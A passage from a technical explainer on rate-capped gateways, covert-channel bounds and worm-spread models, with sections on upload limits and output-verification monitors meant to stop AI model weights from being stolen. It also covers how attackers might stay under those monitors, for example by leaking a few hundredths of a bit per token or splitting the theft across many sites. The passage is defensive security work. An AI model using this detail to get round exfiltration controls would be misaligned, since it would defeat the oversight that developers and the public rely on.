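Without the cap, 100 gigabytes would cross the operator's 10-megabit-per-second link in 22 hours, so the cap adds about three months. The cap does almost nothing against the 1-megabyte agent, which crosses in 80 seconds, too quickly for anyone to react. The 5-gigabyte model crosses exactly as fast as the updates.

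The cap also slows useful traffic. An urgent 500-megabyte fix would take 11 hours, and much longer if it had to wait behind the rest of the week's updates. The operator therefore lets urgent fixes go ahead of routine updates.

The fibre carries repair data as well as updates, so its speed is higher than the rate at which updates get through. With lidi set to 50% repair data, 5 gigabytes of updates become 7.5 gigabytes on the fibre, which take 6.9 days to send at 100 kbit/s and barely fit in a week. The operator could raise the fibre's speed to 150 kbit/s to leave more margin, but an attacker who controlled the sending computer could leave out the repair data and send their own data at the full 150 kbit/s. Any estimate of delay should therefore use the fastest speed the fibre allows.

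### When a cap on bytes works

Suppose a link must carry *L* bytes of useful traffic a day, and a hostile payload is *P* bytes long. The owner can't set the cap below *L* without blocking useful traffic, so an attacker who takes over the whole link needs at most *P* ÷ *L* days to send the payload.

The operator's updates come to about 0.7 gigabytes a day, so the cap can't be lower than that unless the operator imports less. A cap at that rate would delay 100 gigabytes of weights by only about 140 days and a 1-megabyte agent by two minutes.

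A cap on volume can separate hostile traffic from useful traffic only if the hostile payload is far larger. Most malware is much too small for this. A cap works best against someone trying to copy a large model's weights out of the data centre that runs it, because the weights may take up a terabyte or more, while the legitimate outgoing traffic is mostly text.

### Model weights leaving a data centre

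Ryan Greenblatt made this argument in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt proposed limiting the total data that could leave the servers running a model, so that even an attacker who controlled all those servers could not get the weights out over the network. Greenblatt did not claim the idea as original.

Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that this could cheaply stop any theft short of a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance that upload limits and compression would at least be a useful line of defence. The main uncertainty was how much text a developer's best model would produce compared with its size.

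Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had set "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth, among more than 100 security controls introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. It expected to lower the limits over time, until it was very difficult to steal the model's weights before anyone noticed. In its longer report, Anthropic adds that the work forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks. It describes the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, should those become necessary.

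*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026), goes further and sets out what AI developers would need to withstand the most capable state attackers. The group behind the draft includes AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

The draft places the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single site. Hardware caps each enclave's outbound rate, so that the weights stay in even if nobody detects an attempt to steal them. Thiergart and colleagues state that this works only if the models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave. If they aren't, the developer needs other controls.

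The draft lets each developer choose the cap. If a developer wants the theft of a 1-terabyte model to take at least a year, the cap can be no higher than about 254 kbit/s, or 2.7 gigabytes a day. That is only two and a half times the electricity operator's cap.

A cap this low rules out some ordinary work. Developers who train one model across several sites constantly exchange large amounts of data between those sites. The draft requires them to move anything above the cap on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across sites infeasible.

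### Compressing the text

A developer can set a lower cap if the useful text takes up less room. Greenblatt proposed compressing it with a second, weaker AI model that the developer could afford to lose:

1. An outer server receives a user's question and passes it to the protected servers.
2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. A copy of the weak model on the protected side estimates how likely each successive token of the answer was.
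4. The protected side encodes the answer, using fewer bits for likelier tokens, and sends the result over the capped link.
5. The outer server uses its own copy of the weak model to recover the answer and sends it to the user.

A token to which the weak model gave probability *p* compresses to about −log₂ *p* bits. At a probability of 50% that is one bit, and at 99% it is about a seventieth of a bit. Without compression, a token takes 15 to 17 bits.

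Greenblatt hoped for an average of 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a short book for every person on Earth would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the hypothetical future model in the example. In the same proposal, an experiment with small models got below 1 bit per token but seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used a general 7-billion-parameter model to compress text from real conversations with chatbots to 18% of its original size. Adapters trained on particular subjects, such as computer code or business writing, reduced this to 9%. When software chose the adapter from the user's question alone, the figure was 10%.

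Nine per cent is about 1.4 bits per token. At that rate the books would take up 140 terabytes, more than the hypothetical model. So Greenblatt's example depends on compression about 14 times better than the best lossless result Rinberg and colleagues report for chat.

Shorter answers also help. When the researchers asked the strong model to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the compressed size fell from 7.3% of the original to 3.9%, or 3.4% if they kept the shortest of ten rewrites. A user who wanted a full explanation would get less detail.

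The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, tries a problem and then asks a large model, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The protected side can work out Haiku's questions itself, so only the ten answers have to leave, at one bit each. Those ten bits are between 0.06% and 0.37% of the size of a normal Opus answer.

Rinberg and colleagues studied problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not. With Opus's ten answers, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of them on most of the easier test sets and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. But Haiku could make much of this gain without Opus. When it answered its own questions, it solved 19% of such problems in one school mathematics set, compared with 23% with Opus's help, and it did slightly better alone on one algebra set. Opus was also given the correct solution before it answered, which it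 would not have in real use. Lossless compression and short rewrites are much closer to being usable.

Even lossless compression is difficult in practice, because both copies of the weak model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, and AI chips often produce slightly different results from one run to the next. One small difference can garble the rest of an answer.

### When a provider's output rivals its weights

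One objection to a cap is that popular AI services send out a lot of text. Greenblatt cites a 2024 statement by Sam Altman that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 gigabytes, about the size of a trillion-parameter model in 4-bit form. A cap high enough to let all this text out uncompressed would also let the model's weights out in a day, and AI use has grown a great deal since then.

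Compression partly solves this problem. The next table assumes a 1-terabyte model and a provider that produces 1 terabyte of output a day, stored at about two bytes per token. The cap is just high enough to let the compressed output through.

| Compression | Size after compression | Time to send the weights at the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1 day |
| Gzip, an ordinary compression program | 77% | 1.3 days |
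| General language model | 18% | 5.6 days |
| Language model with subject adapters | 9% | 11 days |
| Short rewrites | 3.4% | 29 days |

Eleven days is long enough for a security team to respond, but only if it notices the attack. An attacker who used the whole link would be easy to detect, because every customer would stop getting answers. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to keep sending real answers and hide pieces of the weights in them.

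*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence against attackers who hide stolen model weights in a model's answers. A trusted server reruns some of the queries with the same random choices and checks whether the model would have produced those answers. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to below 0.5% of the traffic, with false alarms below 1%. A theft that would have taken one day would then take more than 200 days.

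The cap slows an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed, while the check slows one who wants to stay hidden. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a leak lasting days or weeks gives people time to intervene, and that one lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth much. The danger is a leak that ends before anyone can act, which could happen if 10,000 servers each sent one ten-thousandth of the weights. A developer therefore has to cap the combined rate at which data leaves all its sites. If ten sites each had the 254 kbit/s cap from the earlier example, an attacker who controlled them all could collect the weights in 37 days instead of a year.

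A developer can also reduce how much output has to leave the data centre. Greenblatt suggests putting researchers who use the model heavily in an adjoining data centre with its own upload limit, and keeping rejected drafts and the model's intermediate reasoning inside. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend removing the reasoning before an answer leaves. They mainly have in mind a developer that uses its strongest model for in-house research and may need to send out very little.

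The case for a cap is strong for such a developer. With lossless compression, 2.7 gigabytes a day can carry about 16 billion tokens. That would be plenty for many research groups, but it is only about an eighth of OpenAI's output, according to Altman's figure.

The case for a cap is weaker for smaller models, which often have the most users. If a cap made a 1-terabyte model take a year to copy out, a 13.5-gigabyte one would take five days. A cap also doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen login to run the model where it is. Greenblatt considers that less bad than losing the weights, but still a serious problem.

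### Caps on connections and messages

A conventional worm is too small for a cap on bytes to slow it much. But many worms try to reach a huge number of machines very quickly, which few ordinary programs do. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson proposed limiting the rate at which a computer can connect to machines it hasn't recently contacted.

Williamson worked at Hewlett-Packard Labs, where a colleague helped to build the program, called a virus throttle. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe how it handles each new connection:

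1. If the destination is one of the five most recent, the connection goes ahead at once.
2. Otherwise, the connection joins a queue.
3. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue, along with any others to the same machine.
4. If 100 connections are waiting, the throttle blocks all further connections.

The throttle delays unusual connections instead of refusing them, so a false alarm normally costs the user a second or two. Twycross and Williamson tested it on real worms and on a harmless test worm that they could set to different speeds:

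| Program | New connections attempted per second | Time until blocked | Connections that got out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 |

They also released Nimda on a network of 16 machines. With no throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. With throttles on three-quarters of the machines, it had reached about half the network by then, and after 70 minutes it still hadn't infected every machine. With throttles on all 16, it didn't spread at all. Throttling only a quarter or half of the machines did little to slow the infection but reduced the worm's traffic. Early trials with users found no noticeable loss of performance.

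The results are impressive for fast worms, but the design still lets a slow worm try many machines. A worm that tries *r* new machines per second fills the queue in roughly 100 ÷ (*r* − 1) seconds. At two per second that takes 100 seconds. At one per second the queue never fills, so a worm could still try 86,400 new machines a day. The AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues tested needed hundreds of model queries for each target, so a worm like it could easily stay under the limit.

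A gateway can be much stricter than a throttle on an office computer, because the owner knows which connections should cross it. The electricity operator expects about four remote repair sessions a year, so its gateway can allow one new connection a day, only to the broker, and raise an alarm at the second attempt. This limit does not slow malware spreading inside the control network. Williamson told ITBusiness.ca that a throttle works best as close to each machine as possible, either on it or in the network switch.

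Caps on messages work similarly. Williamson's *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle* applies the idea to email, since a virus sends messages much faster than a person does and to different addresses.

A cap on messages through a filtered gateway also limits how many times an attacker can try to get past the filter. Suppose each hostile item has a 0.1% chance of passing, independently of the others. If the attacker can send ten items a day, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 97%. At one item a day, it is 31%. The operator needs only one schedule a day, so it can set the cap at two and leave the second message for corrections.

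### Holding everything for a fixed time

The gateway can also hold each item for a set time before releasing it. The crossing time is then the hold plus size ÷ rate. With a three-day hold, the 1-megabyte agent that crossed in 80 seconds takes three days and 80 seconds. The updates arrive three days later, but just as many get through each week.

A hold only postpones an attack unless someone detects the attack before the hold ends. During the hold, a supplier may discover that attackers have tampered with an update and withdraw it, or antivirus companies may learn to recognise a new piece of malware. The operator should therefore repeat its checks at the end of the hold.

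Holding a security fix leaves the machines exposed for longer. The operator could let two senior engineers release an urgent fix early, provided they confirm it with the supplier by phone. This check is needed because an attacker may well try to make a hostile update look urgent.

Holds are particularly effective against malware that needs a conversation. Take the earlier example of a worm that exchanges 24 megabytes with an outside model in 300 queries per target, and suppose that each query depends on the previous answer. This table compares the limits for several hostile activities, assuming that a two-way gateway applies only one limit at a time:

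| Hostile activity | 100 kbit/s | Ten messages a day each way | One new connection a second | One-hour hold each way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send a 1 MB agent | 80 seconds | Less than a day | No real delay | One hour |
| Send 100 GB of weights in 20 files | 93 days | Two days | No real delay | One hour plus the transfer |
| Consult a model 300 times in turn | 32 minutes | 30 days | No real delay if one connection stays open | 25 days |
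| Probe 100 new machines per second | Little delay | Blocked, if the gateway passes only whole messages | Blocked after about a second | Two hours for each reply |

No single limit does well in every row. The worm could make up for some of the 25 days by working on many targets in parallel. The hold would also make remote repair impossible, so the operator exempts repair sessions from it.

### Bursts and spare capacity

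Real traffic is uneven, and a strict cap on every second would make short messages wait for no good reason. Many rate limiters therefore let unused allowance build up to a fixed maximum. The most that can cross in a given time is then:

maximum saved allowance + rate × time

If the operator let 5 gigabytes of unused allowance build up, a week's updates could cross the 10-megabit link in a little over an hour, but so could a 5-gigabyte AI model after a few days of little traffic. A saved allowance of 10 kilobytes lets a schedule cross at once but is too small to help with anything large.

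Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, ran into this problem when they tested caps inside a data centre. They wanted to show that a company was using its AI chips to answer queries and not to train a new model. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between two groups of chips, while answering text queries sent about 10 kilobytes per second, so they could set a cap between the two, at 1 megabyte per second. But loading a model onto the chips at the start exceeded the cap, and generating images came close to it, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second.

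Their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss a short burst between readings. They found it more reliable to raise an alarm when the total passed 2 gigabytes in an hour. They also tried a training method designed to use less bandwidth, which cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and the alarm still detected it. At the cap, however, 100 gigabytes would cross in 28 hours, so anyone who relies on the traffic being too large for the cap has to keep checking that it still is.

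Spare capacity is useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. The operator's cap allows 7.6 gigabytes a week and the updates use 5, which leaves 2.6. An attacker who took over the whole link could bring in 100 gigabytes in 93 days, but the missing updates would soon reveal the attack. Using only the spare capacity would let the updates through, but the transfer would take 39 weeks. If the operator cut the spare capacity to half a gigabyte a week, it would take almost four years.

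A separate cap for each flow is better still. A daily schedule of 3,840 digits needs only a tiny allowance, and an attacker shouldn't be able to use the updates' allowance to send a larger schedule.

### Enforcing the limit in hardware

A software limit works only while the attacker doesn't control the computer that enforces it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own software-only version trivial to spoof, because it ran on the machines it was meant to monitor.

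A link that physically can't exceed the cap avoids the problem. The operator could connect the two sides of its gateway with a slow enough optocoupler, the component in the cheapest DYODE diode. Someone would then have to go to the gateway and replace a part to raise the limit. Simple serial links commonly run at 115,200 bits per second. Two of every ten bits usually mark the start and end of a byte, so the link carries 11,520 bytes of data per second and takes about five days to transfer 5 gigabytes.

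The physical limit applies to the whole link and can't treat schedules and updates differently, so the operator still needs software to enforce the separate caps. That software should run on the checker because the converter is more exposed. If an attacker defeats the software, the slow link still limits the total rate.

Greenblatt recommends the same for data centres: upload cables should be too slow to carry the weights out quickly, even if all monitoring fails. The proposal adds several independent counters, each reading a copy of the light from the fibre, so that a hidden flaw in one supplier's equipment would not defeat them all. Such equipment seems affordable at the outer boundary, where traffic is fairly low. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya estimates that devices to copy the traffic there would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's upfront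 cost.

### How much a hidden message can carry

The capacity of a covert channel is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which it can carry information reliably. A gateway's owners rarely know this capacity because they can't list every way of hiding data, but a rate cap gives them an upper bound without such a list.

If at most *B* bits can cross in a day, the receiver can get at most 2^*B* different sequences of that length, so no encoding can convey more than *B* bits of information. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre over a link, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way.

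The bound has to include timing. If the receiver can distinguish *n* possible arrival times for a message, the choice of time adds at most log₂ *n* bits. The operator can remove this extra capacity by releasing the schedule at the same time every day and sending a dummy file of the same length if no schedule has arrived.

A strict format lowers the bound further. The schedule's 3,840 digits take up 3,840 bytes as ordinary text, but each digit has only ten possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits. The whole schedule can therefore carry at most about 1.6 kilobytes. A 1-megabyte program sent this way to malware already inside would take at least 627 days to arrive.

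Checks on meaning also lower the bound. If the filter allowed only 20 plausible settings for each of the schedule's 960 values, the bound would fall to about 520 bytes a day, and the program would take more than five years to get through. It would actually take even longer, because the schedule also has to run the generators.

A rate limit protects small secrets much less. The outgoing measurements flow at 200 kbit/s, so at most about 2.2 gigabytes a day can leave over that link. An encryption key is often only 256 bits long, and no cap that left the measurements usable would noticeably delay its theft.

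AI providers have the same difficulty. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) improved the check on a model's answers by adding up weak evidence over many of them, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. On each of four models, the method caught a less informed attacker after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It failed to detect some better-informed attackers, who leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token, within 250 answers.

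At 0.03 bits per token, a provider whose output matched Altman's figure for OpenAI would leak about half a gigabyte a day, so a 1-terabyte model would take more than five years to leak. A 256-bit key would leak in only about 8,500 tokens, roughly a dozen long answers. Owners have to protect such secrets in other ways, such as keeping keys in hardware that never reveals them or changing passwords so often that a leaked one soon stops working.

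## Estimating how long a gateway delays an outbreak

A cap on messages limits how often an attacker can try to get malware through the filter, and the pass probability is the chance that each attempt succeeds. Together they give an estimate of how long a gateway will delay an outbreak. To judge whether that is long enough, an owner also needs to know how fast the malware spreads and how quickly people respond.

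### How fast a worm spreads with nothing in its way

A worm that picks its targets at random spreads like an infection in a crowd where anyone can meet anyone. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, write *a* for the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *K* for the number of new victims each copy finds per hour at the start. Later, some attacks hit machines that already have the worm, so only the fraction 1 − *a* of them count:

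rate of change of *a* = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. The infected share at first doubles every 0.69 ÷ *K* hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), then levels off as the worm runs out of machines to infect. *K* rises with the worm's probing speed and with the share of internet addresses that belong to vulnerable machines.

The Code Red worm attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, just over two weeks after Microsoft released a patch. The first version spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy report in *Code-Red* that the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.

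Staniford and colleagues found that a *K* of 1.8 fitted that day's data reasonably well. When the worm resumed spreading on 1 August, *K* was 0.7. The code had not changed, so they infer that owners had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines. Those repairs lengthened the doubling time from 23 minutes to about an hour, according to the formula.

Slammer, in January 2003, was far faster than Code Red. Each copy of Code Red had to wait for replies from the addresses it probed, and managed about 11 probes a second. Slammer needed no reply, so only the speed of its victim's connection limited it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each copy averaged 4,000 probes a second early on.

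| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New victims per copy at the start | 1.8 an hour | 7 a minute |
| Doubling time, by the formula | 23 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Doubling time, as published | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Machines infected | Over 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Time taken | Under 14 hours | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes |

The published doubling times seem to be 1 ÷ *K*, the time one copy needs to find one victim. The 37 minutes matches the *K* of 1.6 that Moore, Shannon and claffy used. The number of infected machines doubles sooner, because new copies start attacking before the older ones have found their next victim.

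The model described Slammer's spread very well for the first few minutes. After about three minutes, the copies were together sending 55 million probes a second, and growth slowed because many links were full. *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms* adds this bandwidth limit to the equations and reproduces Slammer's total probing rate.

Even so, a plain 100 kbit/s link with no filter would have carried about 31 copies of Slammer every second.

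### Faster and slower worms

Random probing wastes most of a worm's attempts. Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm that started with a list of 10,000 likely targets and divided the remaining addresses among its copies. It infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in roughly 15 minutes. They also estimated that a worm with a complete list of targets could finish in under 30 seconds. Two years later, with David Moore, they called the 30-second figure a gross overestimate. According to the passage quoted in *The math behind Flash Worms*, the worm in their new simulation reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds.

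The same 2002 paper describes a slow worm that may be harder to deal with. It spreads through connections that people ordinarily make, such as visits to an infected website, and never probes for targets. Staniford and colleagues thought such a worm could take over some 10 million machines through file-sharing networks without producing traffic that looked unusual. A gateway may delay this kind of worm by months, but nobody would use the time because nobody would know there was an outbreak.

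Internet-wide worms have become rarer since then. Rohlf attributes this to faster patching, less uniform software, better detection, and attackers who would rather keep a valuable flaw secret. A worm that finds a different way into each machine would get around some of these obstacles. Guan and colleagues built such a worm, but it grew linearly at first rather than exponentially, so the formula probably overstates the speed of AI-driven worms for now.

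### Reacting after the outbreak has started

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) examined how quickly defenders would have to react to contain a worm. It simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines and a worm that made 10 probes a second, much like Code Red. The reported results are pessimistic rather than average, since 95% of simulated outbreaks were no worse.

The study compared two defences. A blacklist blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, and a content filter blocks any traffic containing the worm's signature. To keep infections below 1% after 24 hours, the blacklist had to block each machine within 20 minutes of its infection, while the filter had to start within 2 hours of the start of the outbreak. One signature covers every copy of the worm, but a blacklist needs a new entry for each infected machine.

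Faster worms left much less time to react. At 100 probes a second, limiting infections to 10% required a reaction within 3 minutes with the blacklist or 18 minutes with the filter. At 1,000 probes a second, the limit for the filter fell to about 2 minutes.

Signatures lose their advantage if every copy of the worm looks different. In the extreme case, defenders need one signature per infected machine and have the same 20 minutes as with a blacklist. A worm that writes a separate attack for each target comes close to this case. A gateway with an allow-list avoids the problem because it doesn't need signatures.

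These figures assume every machine is protected. With filters at the borders of 75% of customer networks and a 2-hour reaction, the slower worm still infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers.

In simulations, a worm making 100 probes a second infected at least 18% of machines, even when the 100 largest providers filtered traffic with a reaction time of less than a second. Those providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but the worm spread through the remaining 0.3%.

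### Islands joined by gateways

An owner can instead close almost every path in advance by dividing the network into islands connected only by gateways. Malware can spread freely within an island but has to pass a filter to reach the next.

If *C* hostile items a minute reach the gateway and each has pass probability *p*, then on average *C* × *p* items a minute get through. The average wait for the first crossing is:

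1 ÷ (*C* × *p*)

The average can give false comfort, because the first success may come early. If the attempts are independent and arrive at random times, the chance of a crossing within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*Cpt*). With ten hostile items a minute:

| Pass probability | Average wait | Even chance of a crossing within | 5% chance of a crossing within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the filter cannot tell the item from good traffic) | 6 seconds | 4 seconds | Under a second |
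| 1 in 100 | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 hours | 12 hours | 51 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 69 days | 48 days | 3.6 days |

Once a worm has crossed to an island, the gateway no longer slows its spread there. On an island of 1,000 vulnerable machines, a worm with Code Red's *K* would spread from one machine to half of them in just under four hours. With Slammer's *K*, it would take about a minute.

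Some crossings don't start an outbreak, because someone cleans the infected machine before it infects another. Epidemiologists use *R*₀ for the average number of others that each case infects when nobody is immune. In the linked-city model from *Fluctuation effects in metapopulation models* (2010), each infected arrival has a 1 ÷ *R*₀ chance of disappearing before it starts an outbreak. If *R*₀ is 2, half the crossings fail and the 17-hour wait becomes 33 hours. For a worm like Slammer, *R*₀ is so high that almost every crossing would start an outbreak.

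### When attempts grow with the outbreak

The formula treats *C* as fixed, but a growing outbreak outside would normally send more and more hostile items to the gateway. Epidemiologists have studied the same problem for diseases that spread by air travel. Gautreau, Barrat and Barthélemy (2008), in *Global disease spread*, calculated the average time until the first infected traveller reaches a second city, while cases in the first city grow exponentially. For a gateway, let *q* be the number of items per hour that each infected machine outside gets through the filter. Their result then becomes:

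average wait in hours = (ln(*K* ÷ *q*) − 0.58) ÷ *K*

The logarithm makes a large difference. Suppose the worm outside grows like Code Red, and each infected machine sends the gateway one hostile item a minute:

| Pass probability | Average wait with no cap on messages | Average wait with a cap of ten a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.9 hours | 17 hours |
| 1 in a million | 5.4 hours | 69 days |

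With the cap, a filter that is 100 times better delays the outbreak 100 times longer, but without the cap it adds only two and a half hours, because the number of attempts soon makes up for the lower odds.

Studies of travel restrictions show the same weak effect. In *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, reducing the number of travellers from 400 a day to 100 lengthens the median delay from 57 days to 66, and reducing it to 10 lengthens the delay to only 83. These figures assume an *R*₀ of 1.5. At an *R*₀ of 3.5, the delay with 400 travellers a day is 17 days. *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* also finds that delay grows only logarithmically as travel falls, and that restrictions delay the outbreak's arrival by less than 20 days in every country in the model.

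A gateway can do better than these travel restrictions because its cap is a fixed number. When travel is cut by 90%, the number of infected travellers still grows with the epidemic, whereas a gateway capped at ten messages a minute never passes more than ten, however many machines outside are infected. The drawback is that hostile messages crowd out useful ones as infections rise.

Closing an open link only when an outbreak appears may be too late. *Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures* (Borgs, Huang and Zhao, 2025) proves that, in a model of two communities with a little travel between them, enough cases have reached the second community to sustain an outbreak there by the time the outbreak is noticeable in the first. In the uncapped example with a pass probability of 1 in 10,000, the worm has infected only about 170 of the 360,000 machines outside at the average time of the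 first crossing.

Borgs and colleagues also show that reducing transmission enough inside the second community can prevent a large outbreak there even if travel continues. For an island, that means patching and separating the machines behind the gateway. The result about travel bans assumes enough travel to bring in many cases, so it may not apply to a gateway that lets through one hostile item every few months.

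### One working item opens every identical gateway

The island model also assumes that attempts are independent, but real filters mostly produce the same result for the same item every time. An attacker gains nothing by resending a refused item, so *p* has to mean the chance that a new variant passes. Once a variant passes one gateway, its chance of passing at each gateway of the same design is close to 1.

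Suppose ten islands are connected in a row, each behind a gateway that receives ten hostile items a minute, and each item has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. If the gateways have unrelated designs, the worm takes 17 hours on average to get through each one, or about a week in all, ignoring the time it spends spreading inside the islands. If the gateways are identical, the worm takes 17 hours on average to get through the first but only about a minute in total for the other nine, because the copy that got through already carries the variant that works.

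An attacker who can obtain a copy of the filter can search offline, where no cap applies. At 1,000 variants a second, a program would find a one-in-a-million item in about 17 minutes on average, and that item would then get through the real gateway on the first try. The 69-day figure therefore holds only against attackers who have no copy of the filter.

An owner rarely knows which kind of attacker to expect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attacker has to guess, which takes 69 days on average, and a 10% chance that the attacker arrives with a working item and gets through in a few seconds. The overall average delay is still 62 days, but the 10% chance of almost no delay is more useful for planning than that average.

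### A program that gets better at passing

The island model also treats *p* as fixed, but a self-improving program may raise it over time.

If *p* grows exponentially, the mathematics is the same as for a growing outbreak, and a better filter again adds only a logarithmic delay. This table keeps the cap at ten items a minute. The improvement rates are assumptions:

| Pass probability | Average wait, starting at 1 in a million | Average wait, starting at 1 in 100 million |
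| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays the same | 69 days | 19 years |
| Doubles every month | 35 days | 196 days |
| Doubles every week | 17 days | 60 days |
| Doubles every day | 5 days | 11 days |

If the program doubles its chances every week, making the filter 100 times stronger gains about six weeks instead of nearly 19 years. The owner would do better to interfere with the program's improvement by withholding receipts and refusal notices, replacing the filter's code, or changing the format. New code or a new format may make some of what the program has learned useless, though a program that already has a foothold inside could study the new version.

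### Several ways in

If several gateways lead to the same island, their crossing rates add up. Suppose five gateways each receive ten hostile items a minute. Four have a pass probability of 1 in a million, and the fifth has a pass probability of 1 in 1,000. The average wait for the first crossing is about 1 hour and 40 minutes, almost the same as if the fifth gateway were the only one. Improving the other four would not noticeably lengthen the wait.

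The same sum works for the electricity operator. These invented figures assume a determined attacker who controls the computers outside and uses each route as often as the operator allows:

| Route into the control network | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating schedules | 730 | 1 in a million | 1,370 years |
| Software updates | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 years |
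| Remote repair sessions | 4 | 1 in 100 | 25 years |
| USB drives that staff bring in | 50 | 1 in 100 | 2 years |
| All routes together | | | 1.6 years |

The figure of 1,370 years means that malware is very unlikely to enter through the schedules. It shouldn't be taken literally, since neither the operator nor the filter will last that long. If the operator got rid of the USB drives, the total would rise from 1.6 years to about 7. A perfect filter for schedules would add less than a day.

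### What buys the most time

The table compares the possible improvements for five islands in a row, with the same filter design at each gateway, ten hostile items a minute, and a pass probability of 1 in 10,000. People respond after 24 hours by closing all the gateways. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, then all three. As before, the estimates ignore the time the worm spends inside each island.

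| Arrangement | Average time to reach the fifth island | Chance that the worm is in the first island when people respond | Chance that it is in the fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 17 hours | 76% | 76% |
| Five unrelated filter designs | 3.5 days | 76% | 1.6% |
| One hostile item a minute | 7 days | 13% | 13% |
| Response after 2 hours | 17 hours | 11% | 11% |
| All three changes | 35 days | 1.2% | Practically zero |

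Varied filter designs do not protect the first island, but they protect the distant ones very well. Building and maintaining five filters is expensive, and a flaw in a shared software library could make all five fail together. A lower cap helps every island and causes little disruption where useful traffic is light.

A faster response reduces the chance that the worm crosses before people act, though it doesn't lengthen the average wait. The gateway can help people respond sooner, because its refusals are a sign of an attack. At a pass probability of 1 in 10,000, an attacker who has to guess will fail about 10,000 times for each success, and the first refusal comes within seconds. An owner whose staff investigate refused items may therefore have most of the 17 hours to respond. There is no such warning if the attacker arrives with a working item.

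Past outbreaks suggest that 2 hours is optimistic for a human response. Many sites blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, but the worm had already infected nearly all its victims. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because it used a channel that few people needed. In their simulations of containment, Moore and colleagues treated 24 hours as a reasonable minimum for highly motivated specialists to develop and deploy a cure. After Code Red, it took 16 days to fix the flaw on most machines, and thousands still had it after six weeks.

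An owner can work backwards from these times to the pass probability a filter needs. For a 95% chance that nothing crosses before people are ready, the average wait for a crossing has to be about 20 times as long as the response. With ten hostile items a minute, a 24-hour response requires a pass probability of about 1 in 280,000, and a 16-day response requires 1 in 4.5 million. It would be very hard to show by testing that a filter for office documents is that good. With a cap of two items a day, as on the operator's schedules, 1 in 620 is enough for a 16-day response.

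## Testing the gateway, closing other routes and planning for isolation

By the last estimate, the electricity operator's schedule filter needs a pass probability of 1 in 620 or lower to give staff 16 days to respond to an outbreak. The operator has to find out whether the filter is that good, and whether anything can get into the control network without passing through the gateway.

### Hostile test files

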